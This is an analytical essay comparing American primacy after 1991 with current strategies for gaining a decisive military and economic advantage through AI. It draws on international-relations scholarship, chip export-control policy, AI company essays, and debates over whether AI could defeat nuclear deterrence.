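# What American Primacy After 1991 Teaches About Seeking a Decisive Advantage Through AI

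## American primacy after 1991 and the present contest over AI

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, the United States held a larger lead over other states than any great power had in modern times. Its leaders spent much of the next three decades trying to keep and use that lead, with mixed results. Some governments, companies and strategists, many of them American, now have a similar ambition for artificial intelligence (AI). They argue that whoever leads in the most advanced AI could gain a military and economic advantage that rivals would be unable to overcome. Critics reply that American leaders mistook a large lead for a lasting one after 1991, suffered for it, and are now preparing to make the same mistake with AI.

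### Polarity, unipolarity, primacy and hegemony

Polarity is the number of great powers, or "poles", in the international system. A system with one pole is unipolar, one with two is bipolar, and one with several is multipolar. The political scientists Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth give the usual test of a pole in *International Relations Theory and the Consequences of Unipolarity*. The state must command an especially large share of the resources that states use to get what they want, and it must excel in every main component of strength: population and territory, natural resources, economic capacity, military might and competent institutions. Wealth alone is not enough. Japan was very rich around 1990, but its constitution limited its armed forces, so it did not meet this test. Scholars largely agree that the world had four or more poles before 1945, two by about 1950 and one by the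 1990s.

The test is also relative, so a state can stop being the only pole without growing weaker if another state grows stronger.

Unipolarity is a distribution of power in which one state is far stronger than each of the others but does not rule them. The standard example is the United States in the 1990s and 2000s. In 2009 it still produced over 40 percent of the great powers' combined output.

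Writers often use "primacy" without distinguishing a state's position as the strongest power from the strategy of preserving that position. A country can be the strongest power without making staying the strongest the main aim of its policy. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) is a recent example of the strategy. It opens with the aim of keeping the country the strongest and richest in the world "for decades to come".

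Hegemony is control over the main rules and choices of other states, which is more than having the most power. The usual example is American leadership of the Western allies after the Second World War, when the United States did the most to design the institutions that governed their money, trade and defence. According to *Influence and Hegemony* (2017), liberal and realist scholars alike date American hegemony from 1945, when the Soviet Union was becoming a second pole. So a state can be a hegemon over part of the world in a bipolar system. A state can also be the only pole and lack this control. In May 1998, the United States had no rival near it in power, but it could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons.

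In defining unipolarity, Ikenberry and his co-editors separate power as material resources from power as influence, and they warn that even a unipolar state may not get the outcomes it prefers. The warning also applies to AI, because a lead in AI is first of all a lead in resources.

### From 1991 to 2026

In January and February 1991, an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in six weeks. In December, the Soviet Union broke up into fifteen states. The American national security adviser Brent Scowcroft later described his country as "standing alone at the height of power", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's study *Structure, Strategy, and American Power* (2016).

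The gap between the United States and other powers widened in the 1990s. The American economy boomed while growth slowed in Japan and Western Europe and output collapsed in Russia, and American military spending stayed far above any other country's. In 1999 NATO, the American-led military alliance, admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, all former members of the Soviet bloc. The historian Brands (2025) writes in *History's Revenge* that the American goal for the quarter-century after the Cold War was "to make that moment last".

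On 11 September 2001 the Islamist group al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States with four hijacked airliners. American forces invaded Afghanistan, the group's base, within a month. In March 2003 they invaded Iraq, toppled Saddam Hussein's government in weeks, and then fought an insurgency for years. The Taliban, whom American forces had driven from power in 2001, retook Afghanistan in August 2021 as the last American troops were leaving.

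The financial crisis of 2008 began in American mortgage lending and spread to most of the rich world. It hurt the standing of the economic model that American governments had urged on others, and it did much less damage to China. China had joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, with American support. It passed Japan in 2010 to become the world's second-largest economy, and has since overtaken the United States on measures that adjust for local prices.

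Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and in February 2022 invaded the rest of the country, starting the largest war in Europe since 1945. The United States and its allies armed Ukraine and imposed sanctions on Russia. China, India and many other states declined to join the sanctions. In early 2025 the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, described the period of a single superpower as historically "not normal".

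Scholars still disagree about whether that period is over. An essay in Internationale Politik Quarterly contrasts C. Raja Mohan, who thinks the United States is still the only power capable of shaping the international system, with Emma Ashford, who thinks multipolarity has arrived.

### The contest over AI

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training on very large amounts of data. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at most mental work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal calls superintelligence "hypothetical" and notes that researchers disagree about whether it is near.

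American officials have recently blurred the meaning of "superintelligence". When the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), announced new export rules in November, it used "super intelligence (SI) chips" to mean the chips that run ordinary AI systems today. Here the word keeps its older meaning.

The United States and China dominate AI. By Segal's figures, the United States produced forty notable models in 2024, China fifteen and Europe three. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance of the world's large clusters of chips that train and run AI, and China had 15 percent. Segal therefore calls the AI world bipolar.

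The American lead looks much smaller when measured by the quality of the models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) compared the best proprietary models with the best open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier, which American companies hold. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind. The United States leads several times over in computing power, but its lead in published models has so far been about three months.

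Governments can restrict computing power more easily than any other part of the contest, because the best AI chips come from very few suppliers. Since October 2022 the American government has required companies to obtain a licence before they export the most advanced AI chips to China. The requirement is meant to slow Chinese development of frontier models, but it is not an outright ban, and officials can tighten or loosen it. A House committee found that officials had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

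The controls also had a gap. McQue (2026) explains in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that a Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could still use them remotely by renting time in a data centre in another country. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026), reported that Chinese companies got as much as a quarter of their computing power from such arrangements, most notably in Malaysia.

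BIS moved to close this loophole with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres providing "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. They also need one to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the recipient is a qualifying American company. The experts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expected the tighter rules to hurt Chinese labs in the short term and to give the Chinese government another reason to build up its own chip industry.

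### The argument in four premises

The case that strategies for AI dominance repeat the mistakes made after 1991 rests on four premises:

1. Strategies for AI dominance rely on a lead that lasts.
2. American leaders after 1991 also relied on a lasting lead, and they misjudged it.
3. The causes of that misjudgement are present again.
4. Similar failures are therefore likely.

Somebody with a serious argument disputes each of them.

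Official American language fits the claim about a lasting lead well enough. President Trump's preamble to the *AI Action Plan* of July 2025, as Computer Weekly reported, calls on the country to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The government's website for the plan describes a race, which is hard to reconcile with maintaining a lead because a race has a finishing line.

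In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the leader in superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. But he wants a "healthy lead" in order to give democracies a margin of error through a dangerous period and to let the United States establish a nonproliferation regime. A temporary lead might be enough for that, if the United States acted in time.

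People also disagree about how long a lead in AI would last. According to Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), some expect rivals to imitate each breakthrough quickly, while others expect catching up to become slower and costlier. The answer depends largely on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds ask whether models that build their successors unaided would give the front-runner a decisive lead or have more gradual effects. They place the AI company Anthropic and many advocates of tight controls on one side, and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia on the other.

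The claim about the years after 1991 has unexpected support from the American government. The 2025 strategy accuses foreign-policy elites of wanting "permanent American domination of the entire world" and says that they "badly miscalculated". *Three Decades of Delusion* (2020), published in The American Interest, is harsher, describing a drive towards empire that rested on a "glaring inability to calculate power relationships".

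Nuno Monteiro recalls in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that the prevailing view throughout the 1990s was that unipolarity would not last. The columnist Charles Krauthammer had called it a "moment", and the political scientist Christopher Layne has acknowledged that he and Kenneth Waltz predicted a quick return to multipolarity. This consensus went unchallenged until 1999, when William Wohlforth argued that American preponderance could last for decades. A more recent essay, Kritik Bakış's *America's new unipolar moment*, puts the country in its strongest global position since the Second World War.

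If that is even roughly right, American leaders were hardly wrong to expect their lead to last. The White House itself complains instead about the burden of global commitments and the public's unwillingness to bear it. Leaders may have been broadly right about how long the United States would stay on top but wrong about what that position would let them do. Anyone who wants to use the premise against AI strategies has to specify which mistake they mean, because the two have different remedies.

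The old causes may be present again. The essay in Internationale Politik Quarterly argues that officials now admit that the world has changed but still act out of unipolar habit. Levite and Platias see a related temptation to treat a technological lead in one domain as a strategy for a long competition with China.

The starting points differ considerably, however. In 1991 the main rival had just disappeared, while in 2026 a strong one is a few months behind, so complacency from a lack of competition seems unlikely to recur. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* instead traces the American approach to the race for the atomic bomb in the 1940s and the later space race, which would make the danger a repeat of the Cold War. American presidents also commanded the armed forces that made their country dominant in 1991, whereas private companies own the leading AI models.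 Segal notes that American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while federal spending on non-defence AI research was about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year.

A reader could accept everything so far and still doubt that similar failures are likely. The conclusion extrapolates from one case, which Ikenberry and colleagues describe as unprecedented in the modern era, so there is no second example to check it against. Aschenbrenner would add that superintelligence is unlike stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles, and that a record made with ordinary weapons is a poor guide to it. By contrast, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argue in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* that the United States should try to lead in AI, but that China's pursuit of dominance in it is not an existential threat, given American nuclear deterrence and Russia's relative decline. Under the strategy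 of restraint that they favour, a gap between the United States and a rival matters only if it is large enough to undermine American security.

The size of the lead also depends on decisions governments have not yet made. Goujon and Reynolds estimate that strict enforcement of the chip controls would double the American advantage in computing power in 2027, from six times the Chinese total to twelve. By 2030, under the same policy, the advantage could be anywhere from five to seventeen times, depending on how many chips China makes itself.

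## What a decisive advantage through AI would be

A large lead in computing power is not yet a decisive advantage, although writers on AI strategy often conflate the two. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the stronger idea as "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, quote the usual definition, a superiority great enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination". Under this definition, the holder could be a state, a company or an AI system. Bostrom calls the order that might follow a "singleton", a world with one highest decision-making body that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Unipolarity falls well short of a singleton because the weaker states still govern themselves, and so does hegemony because a hegemon has to bargain and tolerate some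 defiance.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use a narrower term, "decisive military advantage", for the advantage the first state with superintelligence would have over every state without it. They argue that the new AI must bring an extremely rapid leap in military capability, because rivals would match a gradual improvement with their own projects, or anticipate it and interfere. It must also remove a nuclear rival's ability to threaten retaliation.

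The nuclear condition exists because nuclear weapons let a weaker state destroy an enemy's cities without first beating its forces, which states generally could not do before 1945. Even if the United States had far better AI and weapons than China and won every battle, China could still destroy American cities if it had second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an all-out war with China that the United States might eventually win but would not risk if it could mean losing one major city. A handful of surviving missiles may therefore be enough to deter, so a leader has to remove nearly all of its rival's missiles before its advantage is decisive.

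In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon says that war between great powers used to resemble a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side usually won. Between nuclear states, it resembles an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has 7 percent of the American population and a tiny economy, yet American superiority has given Washington no noticeable ability to make the Kim government stop building nuclear weapons.

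From here on, "decisive advantage" means only a lead so large that no rival or coalition could resist the leader, even with nuclear weapons. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale sets a similar test, which requires the ability to disable the nuclear arsenals of all other states without suffering unacceptable damage. The United States would not meet this test by disarming China alone, because Russia would still have its nuclear weapons.

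A smaller lead can still win wars. Fearon expects AI to help states take territory from opponents without nuclear weapons, much as early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He thinks it may also help them take marginal territory from nuclear-armed opponents. These gains would be serious but would not change the basic relation between nuclear powers.

### Four claims in one phrase

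In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026), an education writer, responded in September 2026 to warnings that China might take the lead in AI by asking which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, how long it would last, and how a marginal advantage in a frontier model would become military domination. His questions separate four claims that people often make together.

A country has a lead if its AI is better or more plentiful than its rivals' by some stated measure. The lead is decisive if nobody could resist the leader. It is durable if it lasts after rivals have had time to catch up or find a counter. It is usable if the leader can turn the lead into the political result it wants.

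Even a claim to lead in AI depends on whether one counts chips or compares models. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American edge over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, and that the gap of a few months between the two countries' research matters much less.

An advantage can also last without being decisive, as American superiority over North Korea has for decades. A lead might be decisive for only a few months, and its owner would have to act at once or lose the chance. A government might even be able to disarm every rival but find the ability useless, because it was unwilling to kill on that scale or could not be confident that the attack would work.

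The claims that an AI advantage would be overwhelming and that it would last usually appear together. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) attributes the danger of an all-out race to the belief that the first state to reach AGI will enjoy an "overwhelming and enduring" advantage. An advantage could easily have one of these qualities without the other, and the evidence for each is different.

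Believers in AI dominance argue, as Amadori and colleagues reconstruct it, that AI systems will first take over AI research. Each developer's progress will then depend on how good its AI already is, so any gap between the leader and the rest will keep growing. The leader will then use its AI to design and build new weapons that let it stop all other AI programmes, by threat or by force, and make its position permanent.

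A lead could become durable in two ways. The leader could pull so far ahead in research that nobody can follow, or it could forbid rivals who might have caught up from trying. The second way works only if the lead is already decisive and the leader is willing to use it. Both ways also assume that the developer stays in control of its AI. Amadori and colleagues identify this assumption as the point on which believers in dominance differ from people who expect superintelligence to escape human control.

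### What the advocates claim

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of "a year or two or three" in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in 1991. He thinks a lead of "mere months" might be enough if AI improves itself very quickly.

The comparison depends on how much AI would speed up military progress. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's lead over Iraq at 20 to 30 years of military technology. He also expects a vast workforce of automated scientists to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the old pace, a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress. That follows if he is right about the pace, but the calculation covers only the invention of weapons. Armies also have to build them in quantity and learn to use them, and Aschenbrenner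 relies on robot factories to make that fast as well.

Aschenbrenner expects the leader in AI to pull so far ahead that no rival can catch up. He wants the United States to offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. China would accept a nonproliferation regime and safety rules in return for a guarantee of noninterference and a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. He is least sure that the United States will stay ahead. He thinks it leads now, but that China could outbuild it in electricity and data centres, and steal its algorithms or even the trained models.

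Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was more tentative in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips, the result would be a "bipolar world". If it could not, the United States and its allies would have such models to themselves, at least for a while, in a "unipolar world". Amodei did not know whether that world would last, but he thought "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help make smarter AI.

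Amodei uses "unipolar" more narrowly than political scientists do, to describe who has the best models. In his unipolar world, China would still be a great power because it would keep its factories, armed forces and nuclear weapons. In the bipolar case, with AI at parity, he thought China might pull ahead overall because it could direct more talent and capital to military uses and had a large industrial base. If he is right, those advantages would presumably also offset some of an American lead in AI.

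A few months earlier, in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei had imagined democracies turning superiority in AI into an "eternal 1991", a phrase that Amadori and colleagues quote. American power looked most complete in 1991, and the phrase implies that AI could make that kind of dominance permanent.

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two scenarios. In the first, the American government closes the gaps in its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from distilling American models, or training their own models on the American ones' outputs. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the second, the government does not act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts AI faster than the United States does, in both its economy and its army, and sells poorer countries cheap AI services that run on older chips.

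The lead Anthropic describes is about as long as Aschenbrenner's, but the company claims much less for it. It objects to the word "race" because the word falsely implies a finish line after which one side has won. It says that a country with slightly weaker models could gain the upper hand by adopting them faster. Anthropic wants the lead to bring influence over the rules and norms for AI, and leverage over China on AI governance and trade. That is closer to hegemony than to a decisive advantage. The company makes a bolder claim about durability, that an advantage in computing power "compounds" into a lasting lead. More chips allow more experiments, which yield better algorithms, and the resulting models help to build their successors.

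By September 2026 that last mechanism had begun to worry Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) reported that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its next generation, and warned that it could advance faster than people could understand and control it. He proposed that companies slow the growth in their models' capabilities. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would coordinate their limits, and governments would then try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. He thought that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk, and that the United States could keep its lead during a coordinated slowdown.

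On this view, the lead is time that can be used for safety. Amodei still wanted to protect it. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. In November, he insisted in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the world must not allow "authoritarian states to build AI first". But a slowdown restrains recursive self-improvement, which was supposed to make a temporary lead durable. The lead may also be too short. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

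| | Is there a lead? | Is it decisive? | Is it durable? | What is it for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Yes, but China could steal it | Yes, even against nuclear weapons | Yes, perhaps permanently | Imposing a nonproliferation deal |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Only if China cannot get millions of chips | Left open | Possibly | A "commanding" global position |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Several months, and 12 to 24 by 2028 with tighter controls | No, since there is no finish line | Yes, through computing power | Setting rules, bargaining with China |
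| Amodei, September 2026 | Yes | Warns of grave danger if China leads | Something to protect while slowing down | Buying time for safety |

### What governments say they want

Until 2022, American officials tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in chip technology. That September, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the country now had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips. The export controls followed in October. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American policymakers had by then shifted their worry from the misuse of AI in general to China in particular, fearing that a China with AGI would gain "unspecified advantages". The largest possible lead is an odd goal because officials can't know when they have enough, and nobody has to specify what the lead is for.

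In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further and recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, as Katzke and Futerman report. The analogy with the atomic bomb makes sense only if there is something to be first to and being first matters a great deal. Katzke and Futerman, who argue that such a race would defeat its own purpose, noted that this was a minority position. Most of Washington still wanted a general technological advantage over China, which does not require reaching superintelligence first.

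The *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 has the grandest language, but part of its content is commercial. Anthropic points to the plan's aim of promoting exports of American AI technology, which is a bid for market share and the influence that comes with it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary safety commitments by AI companies, and its title uses "Super Intelligence" in the loose official sense. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Neither document commits the government to seeking a decisive advantage in the strict sense.

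China's government also officially aims to lead, and its 2017 AI plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But its recent AI+ Initiative emphasises using AI in the economy and the state apparatus, along with "embodied intelligence", meaning AI in robots and other machines. That looks more like a plan to use AI widely than an all-out effort to build superintelligence. In 2024 Aschenbrenner also wrote as if the Communist Party had not yet woken up to AGI, describing what would happen "if and when" it did.

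The evidence on whether China is racing to build AGI is mixed. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective, and Anthropic describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented laboratories pursuing frontier AI. Even if China's government is not racing, it may refuse to settle for second place. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept any agreement to slow AI down that leaves it permanently behind.

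### Could AI defeat nuclear retaliation?

Aschenbrenner writes that the advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". If he is wrong, much of the rhetoric about the race has no basis. An article in Lawfare points out that the winner will not "rule the world" if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, and that if AGI does undermine deterrence, it gravely threatens international security whoever wins.

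The hard cases are the weapons that states built to survive a first strike. China and Russia put some of their nuclear missiles on submarines and some on mobile launchers, which an enemy has to find before it can destroy them. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors and analysis to locate the launchers and even the quietest submarines. Millions of mouse-sized drones might slip behind enemy lines and sabotage nuclear forces. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that survived.

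AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* lists the demanding requirements of a disarming strike. The attacker has to track every missile submarine in real time and destroy them all within minutes. It has to find mobile launchers and keep them in view long enough to hit them. Hardened silos have known positions, but destroying one takes almost a direct hit. A working missile defence would make all of these tasks easier, because the strike could succeed even if it missed a few weapons.

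An attacker that must destroy every target needs more than a high chance of destroying each one. If it has a 99 percent chance against each of a hundred launchers, and the attempts are independent, its chance of destroying all of them is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37 percent. At 99.9 percent per launcher, the chance rises to about 90 percent, which still leaves roughly one chance in ten that at least one launcher survives.

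Fearon objects that the attacker could not even know these numbers. Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike on a real country, so any estimate would come from simulations full of assumptions, and he does not see how AI could work out the reliability of thousands of untested steps. He relies on limits that apply to any intelligence. For example, no machine can predict which plan a general will pick if he decides by a coin toss it cannot see. Fearon also cites Edward Geist, who holds that no computer could solve the problem of combining the sensor data for such a strike, but Fearon's own point is weaker and easier to accept.

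The defender would also respond. It could build decoys to multiply the targets and hide missile submarines in Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters cannot go. It could protect its nuclear command systems from hacking by isolating them from outside networks more thoroughly than it does now and using code tables on paper. A cyberattack that still succeeded would probably disable the systems only temporarily, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered.

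According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 missile-defence interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of a hit. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, and each shot were independent, it would stop each warhead about 96 percent of the time. It would run out of interceptors after eleven warheads, with about a 63 percent chance of having stopped them all, and China has hundreds of warheads. Pimpale considers the present system grossly inadequate, but thinks that falling costs could let a superpower buy thousands of ground-based interceptors and some 100,000 space-based ones within its normal defence budget.

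Fearon doubts that even this would be enough. New hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and a nuclear bomb does not have to arrive by missile. A state could send it by underwater drone, or smuggle it in years ahead, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly because it worries about American missile defence. Fearon argues that AI would need something close to universal mind control to rule out every such route.

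Fearon's opponents have a stronger argument about timing than about physics. Pimpale notes that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, where a surprise attack could catch them. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's summary of the AI Frontiers article, AI-assisted research could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, and states with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures quickly enough. Fearon partly agrees. He accepts that AI might well improve the odds of a successful first strike if a rival's nuclear forces stayed as they are, and that the rival's politics and organisation would affect how quickly it reacted.

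Still, most of the countermeasures he lists are cheap, and a state does not need AGI to adopt them. Dispersing launchers and building decoys are ordinary military tasks. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani take a similar view in an interview with 80,000 Hours. They say AI could plausibly help to track submarines and recognise mobile launchers, but that physics and countermeasures limit how much it can help. Fearon's argument seems more convincing where a rival sees the danger and prepares, but the case for a decisive advantage is much stronger against a rival that is slow to notice.

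Worry about a disarming strike could do damage even if Fearon is right. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A government convinced that its deterrent was about to fail might attack first, although the disarming strike it feared was never possible.

Timing matters as much as technology in the AI Frontiers argument. Thousands of interceptors on the ground and 100,000 in space would take years to build, and the leader would have to stay ahead the whole time while its rivals watched the launches and added decoys. The American lead in published models is a matter of months. Aschenbrenner suggests that superhuman hacking might disable an enemy's forces before anyone had built new weapons, but nuclear command systems are among the hardest targets to hack. Without such a shortcut, a lead in AI could become decisive only if it lasted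 for years.

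## How long American primacy lasted and who forecast it correctly

Nobody can yet observe how long a lead in AI lasts, but we have thirty-five years of evidence on American primacy. Several prominent writers forecast at the start how long it would last, some of them with dates, so we can check who was right. The result depends partly on how one measures a lead.

### Ways to measure the lead

The simplest measure of primacy is a country's share of world output. By World Bank figures at market exchange rates, the United States produced about 25 percent of world output in 1995, 23 percent in 2010 and 26 percent in 2024. *The Unipolar Moment* (Krauthammer, 1990) put the American share at 22 to 26 percent for the whole twentieth century, except just after the Second World War, when its competitors were in ruins. By this measure the United States has not declined. China's share rose from about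 2 percent to 17 percent between 1995 and 2024, while Japan's fell from about 18 percent to less than 4.

The American lead in output over the second-largest economy was slightly larger in 2024 than in 1995. Japan produced about 73 percent as much as the United States in 1995, when the yen was at a record high, and China produced about 64 percent as much in 2024. But Japan was an American ally with limited armed forces, while China is a military rival.

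The American share of world military spending declined modestly, from about 41 percent in 2011 to 37 percent in 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. China's share in 2024 was about 12 percent. These figures understate China's effort because soldiers and shipyard workers cost less there. They also leave out earlier spending, which matters because a navy takes decades to build.

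In 2003, the political scientist Barry Posen proposed looking at what armed forces can do. He argued that American primacy rested on "command of the commons", where the commons are the open sea, space and the air above about 15,000 feet. A state has command if it gets far more military use out of these areas than anyone else, can credibly threaten to shut others out, and would win a fight over them. Posen also described "contested zones", such as coastal waters, low altitudes and cities, where a weaker opponent could still do serious damage.

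In *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), Brooks and Wohlforth compared China with the United States in thirteen categories of equipment that support command of the commons, including aircraft carriers, heavy transport planes and satellites. China had less than 20 percent of the American level in eight categories and more than a third in only two, military satellites and the group of cruisers and destroyers. The United States had 68 nuclear submarines, which China could not track. China had 12, which were noisy enough for the American navy to follow in deep water. Brooks and Wohlforth thought China would need decades to close these gaps.

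Their count measures the ability to fight anywhere in the world. A war over Taiwan would take place largely in what Posen called a contested zone, close to Chinese bases, where a country can fight well without long-range transport planes.

### Net power, with an example

Michael Beckley, another political scientist, argued in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that total output is a misleading measure of power because a large population consumes most of what it produces, and power depends on the surplus. Nineteenth-century China, for example, had a larger economy than Britain but lost the First Opium War to it. Beckley's rough measure, here called net power, multiplies a country's output by its output per person to account for both size and efficiency.

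In 1995, China's output was $0.73 trillion, or about $610 per person. Multiplying the two gives 445. American output was $7.6 trillion, or about $28,700 per person, which gives about 218,000. Only the ratio of these products is meaningful, and it puts China at about one five-hundredth of American net power. The same calculation for later years uses World Bank figures in current dollars at market exchange rates.

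| | Output, US | Output, China | Output per person, US | Output per person, China | China's output as a share of US output | China's net power as a share of US net power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | $7.6 trillion | $0.73 trillion | $28,700 | $610 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 2010 | $15.0 trillion | $6.1 trillion | $48,600 | $4,600 | 40% | 4% |
| 2024 | $29.2 trillion | $18.7 trillion | $85,800 | $13,300 | 64% | 10% |

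China's output went from that of a minor economy to near that of the United States in a single generation, but China is still far behind in net power. Net power is output multiplied by output per person, which equals output squared divided by population, so a larger population lowers it. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so with equal output it would have only about a quarter of American net power. It would need about twice American output to draw level.

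The trend in net power is less reassuring. Between 1995 and 2024, China's output grew a little more than sixfold relative to American output, but its net power grew about fiftyfold relative to America's.

The choice of prices matters as much as the choice of formula. Adjusted for what money buys in each country, China's output in 2024 was about 131 percent of America's, and its net power was about 41 percent. Market exchange rates better measure what a country can buy abroad, such as machinery or oil, while local prices better measure what it can pay its own soldiers and shipbuilders to do. A government preparing for war needs both foreign goods and domestic labor, so neither set of figures is enough on its own.

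The Chinese data may also be wrong. Brooks and Wohlforth cite the economist Luis Martinez, who used satellite images of lights at night to estimate that Chinese growth in recent decades was about a third lower than officials reported. In 2007 Li Keqiang, a provincial leader who later became premier, told the American ambassador that he did not trust the country's "man-made" output figures and looked at measures such as electricity use instead. If Martinez is right, China is further behind than the table shows on every economic measure.

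### Krauthammer: three or four decades

Krauthammer wrote in late 1990, when the Soviet Union still existed and Iraq still occupied Kuwait. Most commentators expected Japan and Germany, or a united Europe, to become the new great powers. He thought they were mistaken because wealth was necessary for power but not sufficient. Germany and Japan had done little after Iraq's invasion, while the United States had sent an army.

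Krauthammer expected great powers "coequal with the United States" to appear in "perhaps another generation or so". He thought the unipolar moment would last three or four decades, or only one if Americans ruined their economy. The historian Paul Kennedy and others had warned of "imperial overstretch", in which a great power takes on more commitments abroad than its economy can support. Krauthammer replied that the United States spent 5.4 percent of its national product on defence, not much more than half the share it had spent under President Kennedy, and planned to cut this to about 4 percent by 1995. He saw the dangers at home, in low savings, poor schools, and a public that wanted more government benefits without paying for them. He was confident that the country could afford its position but much less confident that voters would support it.

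Krauthammer's thirty to forty years, counted from 1990, end between 2020 and 2030, which is about when China became a serious competitor. He was right that no equal would appear in the 1990s or 2000s, and right to dismiss Japan and Germany. He was probably wrong to expect a world like the one before 1914 to follow, with several equal powers. Brooks and Wohlforth find that France, Germany, India, Japan, Russia and Britain are all far behind both the United States and China. Only India has the population to join them, and it is too poor to do so until much later in the century.

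Many people at the time thought Krauthammer was exaggerating American strength. In *The Unipolar Moment Revisited*, he recalled that they took his argument for either wild optimism or American arrogance. In hindsight, his estimate of how long American primacy would last was among the more cautious ones.

### Waltz: soon, then no date

Kenneth Waltz was the leading theorist of the view that the distribution of power among states largely shapes how they behave. In 1993 he expected China, Japan, and either Germany or a West European state to become great powers in perhaps ten to twenty years. By 2013 only China had come close.

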